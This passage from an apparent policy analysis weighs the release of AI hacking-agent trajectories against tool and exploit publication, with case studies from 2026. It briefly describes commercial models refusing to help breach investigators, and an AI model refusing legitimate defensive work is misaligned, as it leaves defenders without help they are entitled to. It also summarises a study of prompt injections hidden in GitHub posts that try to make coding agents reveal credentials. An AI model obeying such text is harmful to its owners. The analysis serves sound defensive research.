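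Staged recordings also have a drawback, because a detector trained on them can rely on incidental details. One detector did poorly on sessions from a different agent, rating the attack higher in only about 66% of pairs. It relied on the number of temporary files, which the original agent always created and the new one often did not. Fake secrets could cause a similar failure, though they did not cause this one. If every stolen file in a dataset goes to one of three reserved address ranges, a detector that reads addresses may learn to look for them and miss a real theft.

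Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, are stricter with records of agents doing web and coding tasks. They leave out credentials, raw browser sessions and unredacted request logs, or replace them with hashes and notes on what they removed. Outsiders can still check which run produced a result, how long the run took and how much text the model processed. Applied to hacking logs, this policy would protect the people in them and future victims, but it would also make the logs nearly useless for training.

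Nakibly and Babo (2026) made almost the opposite choice in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. They searched 142.7 million posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The results included 43 attacks, many of which tried to make an agent reveal its owner's credentials. Nakibly and Babo replaced any credentials with a placeholder and removed usernames, but otherwise released the attack text unchanged. They argue that withholding it would hurt defenders, because agent developers need real attacks to test their systems. The release includes a warning never to give the text to an agent that can take actions.

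The case for publishing the 43 attacks is strong. All of them were already public, and 34 were still online and unchanged in November 2026. Defenders also have a specific remedy, which is to remove the hidden comments before a model reads the posts. When Nakibly and Babo tried the attacks on five models, one model followed 8 of them and the other four followed none. Removing the comments stopped all 8. The case for publishing a hacking trajectory is weaker, because no single filter can block what it teaches.

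Removing the usernames probably achieved little. Nakibly and Babo identify attacks by project and post number, so a reader can look up who posted any attack that is still online. A hacking log that quoted a public bug report would have the same problem, because searching for the quotation could lead to the people involved.

### Two bird flu papers

In a dispute over influenza research in 2011 and 2012, a government tried to redact technique rather than identities. Two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. About 60% of people known to have caught the natural virus had died. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements from the dispute.

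In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government began planning a system to give those details to people with a legitimate need. The board could not force anyone to comply, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes, but the journals held the papers back and the researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work.

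The World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012 to discuss the plan. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two. Laboratories in many countries needed the details, and nobody had a workable way to decide who qualified, send them the information and keep it confidential. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. Ken Berns, a member of the advisory board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that there was no good international system for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to run one.

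In March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other after further revision. The practical difficulties were part of the reason, but the researchers had also clarified their results, and most of the board now thought that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The board also expected the details to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in natural viruses, and it worried that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The US government accepted this advice in April. Collins (2012) wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information had clear value and had to reach the people who could use it.

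The objection that experts could reconstruct redacted details applies well to sessions that AI models record on practice machines. It applies less well to experienced testers' corrections, because an outsider could not easily work these out from a redacted log.

The comparison fails in several other ways. An editor could cut the methods and the list of mutations from a flu paper and leave its main finding intact. In a trajectory, the technique runs through the whole record, so there is no separate part to cut. The flu plan also needed governments and laboratories around the world to cooperate on short notice. A company that licenses hacking logs can choose its customers and sign contracts with them, so the lack of an international system is not a good argument against restricting access to the logs. And a pandemic could kill millions of people, so flu research justifies more secrecy than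 most hacking data.

The flu papers also had independent reviewers, who examined the full text, heard from the researchers and received a classified security briefing before they changed their minds. Alias Robotics decides for itself what to remove from its logs.

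## Whether published hacking tools help attackers or defenders more

Most evidence about what happens after hacking material becomes public concerns tools and exploits, not trajectories. Switzerland's November 2026 warning about attacks with AI agents, for example, names two publicly available tools but no training data. This omission doesn't show that published trajectories are harmless, because investigators can often identify the tool an attacker ran but seldom the data used to train the model that directed it. Tools and exploits are therefore the closest available comparison, although some of their effects depend on features that trajectories lack.

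### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

In late September 2026, the security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, a free, open-source AI penetration-testing platform. ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version two months later because attackers around the world were increasingly using such tools, including CyberStrikeAI. It still offers a closed edition with more features, but only to "verified enterprises".

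Before the withdrawal, the project had more than 1,300 forks (copies that other developers can change and maintain), according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Some independent copies stayed online. A notice in the software told users to run it only on systems they owned or had permission to test, but nothing enforced this.

ThreatBook has a commercial reason to prefer the closed edition, just as Alias Robotics has one to restrict its logs. It also advises people to question the safety of the remaining copies. A small business that follows this sensible advice loses a free way to test its network, while a criminal can keep using a copy. The withdrawal may still do some good over time, because the copies no longer receive the company's improvements.

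Like Alias Robotics' harness, the platform records its sessions, so someone who runs a copy may be able to collect trajectories.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The Russian security company Kaspersky found that attackers had used CyberStrikeAI against educational organizations in Africa and Latin America. The Hacker News reports that they used it after breaking in, and went from surveying a network to controlling all of it. They needed less than 60 minutes to steal data, according to ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026). Microsoft linked the same tool to an intrusion at an internet provider. The attackers reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

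Italy's national cybersecurity agency reported a rise in AI-agent attacks on Italian targets. Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* lists ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and a version of DeepSeek Harness as the four tools criminals used most. All four are open source and began as tools for penetration testers. The agency's incident-response team warned that even attackers "with little structure" could now achieve results that used to require skilled people.

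Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed its first cases of attacks involving AI agents on November 24. It wrote in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that every such attack it knew of had succeeded. But two days later its director counted five attacks, of which four had succeeded, according to Constantin (2026) in *Swiss cyber chief*. Three of the five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. The NCSC has not said which tools the attackers used. It named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of agents reachable over the internet, and estimated that the number of such agents had almost doubled since October.

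These reports show that attackers use published AI tools and that some attacks are very fast. They are much weaker evidence of how many attacks the tools caused. Four successes in five cases is not a reliable success rate, because companies are more likely to notice and report attacks that worked. The count of reachable agents can include agents run by professional testers. Most importantly, none of the figures compares attackers who had the tool with similar attackers who did not.

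*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. The forecast is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells protection. Some known users of the tools were not beginners. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike and Kaspersky attribute attacks with ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI to hackers linked to China. Such groups may well have had other tools.

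### Whether the attackers needed these tools

Someone who lost access to CyberStrikeAI could switch to one of several similar tools. Google found Russian-speaking hackers using another AI system, which it calls exploit_agent, in what it describes as the first fully automated cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The NCSC notes that AI agents often exploit weak passwords and known software flaws, which attackers could exploit long before AI agents existed. Probably no single tool was essential to most of these attacks.

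But a substitute can be good enough to carry out an attack without being as convenient. ARTEX is the newest of the AI hacking frameworks that researchers counted online, and by far the most widely deployed. This suggests that people don't consider all of them equivalent, though publicity may explain part of ARTEX's popularity.

A tool can also help attackers by making them faster. If a criminal could break into two small companies a month by hand and ten with an agent, the agent would account for eight of the ten victims, even though the criminal needed no new kind of skill. Asking only whether an attack was possible without the tool would leave out those eight.

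The alternatives exist because other developers published them. Withdrawing one of five similar tools may change very little, but keeping all five private from the start might have slowed attackers considerably. A series of small dataset releases raises the same problem, since each release may help attackers very little even if the whole series might help them considerably.

### ARTEX after its removal

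The developer of ARTEX withdrew its code on October 8, 2026, after security companies linked it to intrusions by state-aligned groups. Researchers counted 8,427 of the tool's control consoles that were visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after October 8.

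The count can't establish that the withdrawal backfired. Use of ARTEX might have grown just as quickly if the code had stayed up, because news of the attacks was spreading. The withdrawal may also have attracted attention. Someone published an English translation the same day, which brought in new users. But the translation does not explain most of the growth, since about 80% of the consoles with a readable title were in Chinese and 19% were in English.

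The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counted twice. Many consoles belonged to researchers and professional testers. Half were reachable for no more than about eight days, so some may have been brief experiments. Even so, removing the original code did not stop the tool from spreading, and about 4,200 consoles were online in the final week.

### Exploit code and later attacks

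Researchers have studied the publication of exploits for much longer, and with larger samples. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities from 2009 to 2018. Exploit code was public for 12.8% of them. Attackers exploited 5.5%, and public code existed for about half of those. These shares imply roughly the following numbers:

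| | Vulnerabilities | Exploited by attackers | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public exploit code | 9,700 | 2,100 | 22% |
| Without public exploit code | 66,300 | 2,100 | 3% |

A flaw with public exploit code was therefore about seven times as likely to be used in real attacks, but publishing the code did not necessarily cause all of that difference. People who write exploits and people who break into computers both prefer serious flaws in widely used software. Someone may also publish an exploit after attacks have begun, so that defenders can check whether they are vulnerable. Attackers also exploited about 2,100 flaws that had no public code.

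Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014) tried to make a fairer comparison in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*. They borrowed a method from early research on smoking and lung cancer, matching flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws they had not. Choosing which flaws to fix by their high severity scores was no better than choosing at random. Public exploit code was a significantly better indicator of risk, and an exploit's presence on criminal markets was better still. Matching removes some differences between flaws, but it can't rule out that attackers and exploit publishers were independently drawn to the same ones.

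Other studies measured the effect of announcing a flaw, with or without exploit code. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone announced them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After the announcements, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. That increase supports secrecy, although the largest multiples probably started from very few attacks. The study also supports disclosure, because victims went most of a year without knowing what to fix.

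*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, 2011) reports smaller effects, based on security alerts from 960 clients of one company. When people disclosed a flaw immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more targets, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower, possibly because defenders also acted sooner. Earlier attacks still harm organizations that take weeks to install a fix.

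### Older hacking tools

Attackers were using published hacking tools long before AI agents. In research for the 2020 Virus Bulletin conference, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer searched malware samples and attack reports for traces of 129 open-source offensive tools. He found that users ranged from minor criminals to state-backed groups, and that they rarely adopted tools that required deeper understanding, even powerful ones. An AI agent that can operate a complicated tool for its user reduces the need for that understanding, so past adoption may understate future misuse.

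The security company Recorded Future tracked more than 10,000 servers that controlled malware in 2020. It attributed more of them to Cobalt Strike, a commercial product whose maker vets buyers, than to Metasploit, a free exploit framework (1,441 versus 1,122). Criminals get around the vetting by using cracked copies. Both numbers may overstate the tools' share of attacks, because defenders know these tools well and can recognize their servers more easily than those of private malware. The numbers also don't show how many of these attackers would have bought or written something else without these tools.

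Unauthorized copies can sometimes be suppressed. In 2023 Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, began working with Microsoft and a health-sector security group to shut down servers running unauthorized copies of it. In 2025 Fortra reported that the number of these copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years. The campaign required court orders, and copyright gave Fortra a legal basis for acting. The developer of an open-source tool would find this harder, because an open-source license normally lets people keep and share their copies.

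### What defenders gain

Successful attacks often lead to incident reports, but there is usually no record of a break-in that was prevented because someone found the flaw first. Counting known cases will therefore make published tools look worse for defenders than they are.

The best-measured benefit of openness is faster software repair. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publicly disclosing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This supports the old argument that publicity forces companies to act.

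AI tools can also find and repair flaws directly. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, competing systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source software and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task. The finalists were to release their systems as open source. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later found far more flaws with a restricted model, which suggests that openness matters less for finding flaws in major software than for letting people without access to such models search for flaws too.

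Small organizations have the most to gain from that. In the warning that described AI attacks, the NCSC also advised companies to test their systems regularly, themselves or with outside help. An inexpensive test should catch problems such as weak passwords and known flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reports that organizations in its free scanning program typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. But it doesn't compare them with similar organizations outside the program, and those that join may already be more careful. The agency runs the scans itself, so it can help small organizations without publishing a hacking tool.

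A test prevents an attack only if someone acts on the results. An attacker benefits as soon as they find one flaw they can use, while a small company has to run the test, understand the report and repair its systems, sometimes after waiting for a supplier. The NCSC recommends installing critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, which many small companies would struggle to do. A newly published AI hacking tool therefore probably helps attackers more at first. Defenders may gain more later if they test regularly and fix what they find, but nobody has measured whether that happens or how long it takes.

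### Detection built from attack records

Publishing a tool also lets defenders study it. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 forks, according to The Hacker News. Lists of hostile addresses became outdated because the agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Patterns of behavior, such as the timing of sign-in attempts, were more useful because they stayed the same across versions. Otto reports that Google's analysts also found that AI attack tools favor speed over stealth and leave conspicuous traces.

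Trajectories could help defenders find such patterns in tools they can't obtain. But a trajectory records an attack from the agent's side, including its reasoning and commands, while a hospital trying to detect the attack sees network traffic and events on its own machines. The ideal dataset for most detection systems would contain labeled records of that traffic and those events, from both attacks and ordinary activity. A publisher could release these records without the agent's replies, which are the most useful part of a trajectory for training another hacking agent. Researchers who want to predict an agent's next move would still need fuller logs, which they could receive under restrictions.

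### When models refuse to help defenders

Hugging Face's investigators had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyze the July 2026 breach because commercial models refused to help. The same problem affects many kinds of defensive work. An investigator trying to learn what an attack did has to show the model the attack, and a safeguard that relies mainly on the text may not be able to distinguish the investigator from the attacker. A publisher using a commercial model to label or redact hacking logs could have the same problem, and would also be sending the secrets in those logs to another company.

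This incident is good evidence for letting defenders run capable models themselves, though it is only one case. It is weaker evidence for publishing trajectories, because the investigators found a model that could do the work and didn't need to train it on hacking logs first. Better training data might improve such models, but examples of people investigating attacks would probably help more than examples of people carrying them out. The defensive sessions in the CAI Dataset could serve this purpose with less risk.

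### From tools to training data

The effects of publishing tools and exploits apply unevenly to trajectories:

| Effect of publishing a tool or exploit | Would a set of trajectories have the same effect? |
|---|---|
| Copies survive a withdrawal | Yes, and models trained on the data would survive too |
| Attackers can use it within days | Usually not, because someone must first train a model |
| Publicity pushes a company to fix its product | Rarely, because most of the technique does not depend on one product |
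| The value to attackers falls as people install fixes | Only for the particular exploits in the logs |
| Defenders can learn to recognize it in use | Partly, since they can study the behavior, but a trained model need not carry a visible mark of its data |
| Small organizations can use it to test themselves | Only through a model that somebody has trained |

Trajectories are less immediately dangerous than a finished tool such as CyberStrikeAI because an attacker must first train a model on them, whereas anyone could copy the tool with almost no effort. The benefits to defenders are delayed for the same reason. A clinic that can run a free testing tool still has no direct use for trajectories.

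Once someone has trained and shared a good model, the delay largely disappears. Punto Informatico notes that the tools named in the Italian warning let users choose among different AI models, so an attacker who already runs one of these tools might need to change only the model. Thousands of ARTEX consoles were online in late November, which suggests that many people, both honest users and attackers, could quickly benefit from a better model.

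Restricted access may also work better for trajectories than it did for Cobalt Strike. A company can't easily sell a penetration-testing tool without putting working copies on customers' machines, where thieves can find them. A publisher of trajectories can avoid this by letting most customers use the data only under supervision. If a copy leaks, though, the publisher will have more trouble finding its users than Fortra did. Investigators can search the internet for servers that run a particular tool, but a criminal can train a model on stolen logs in private.
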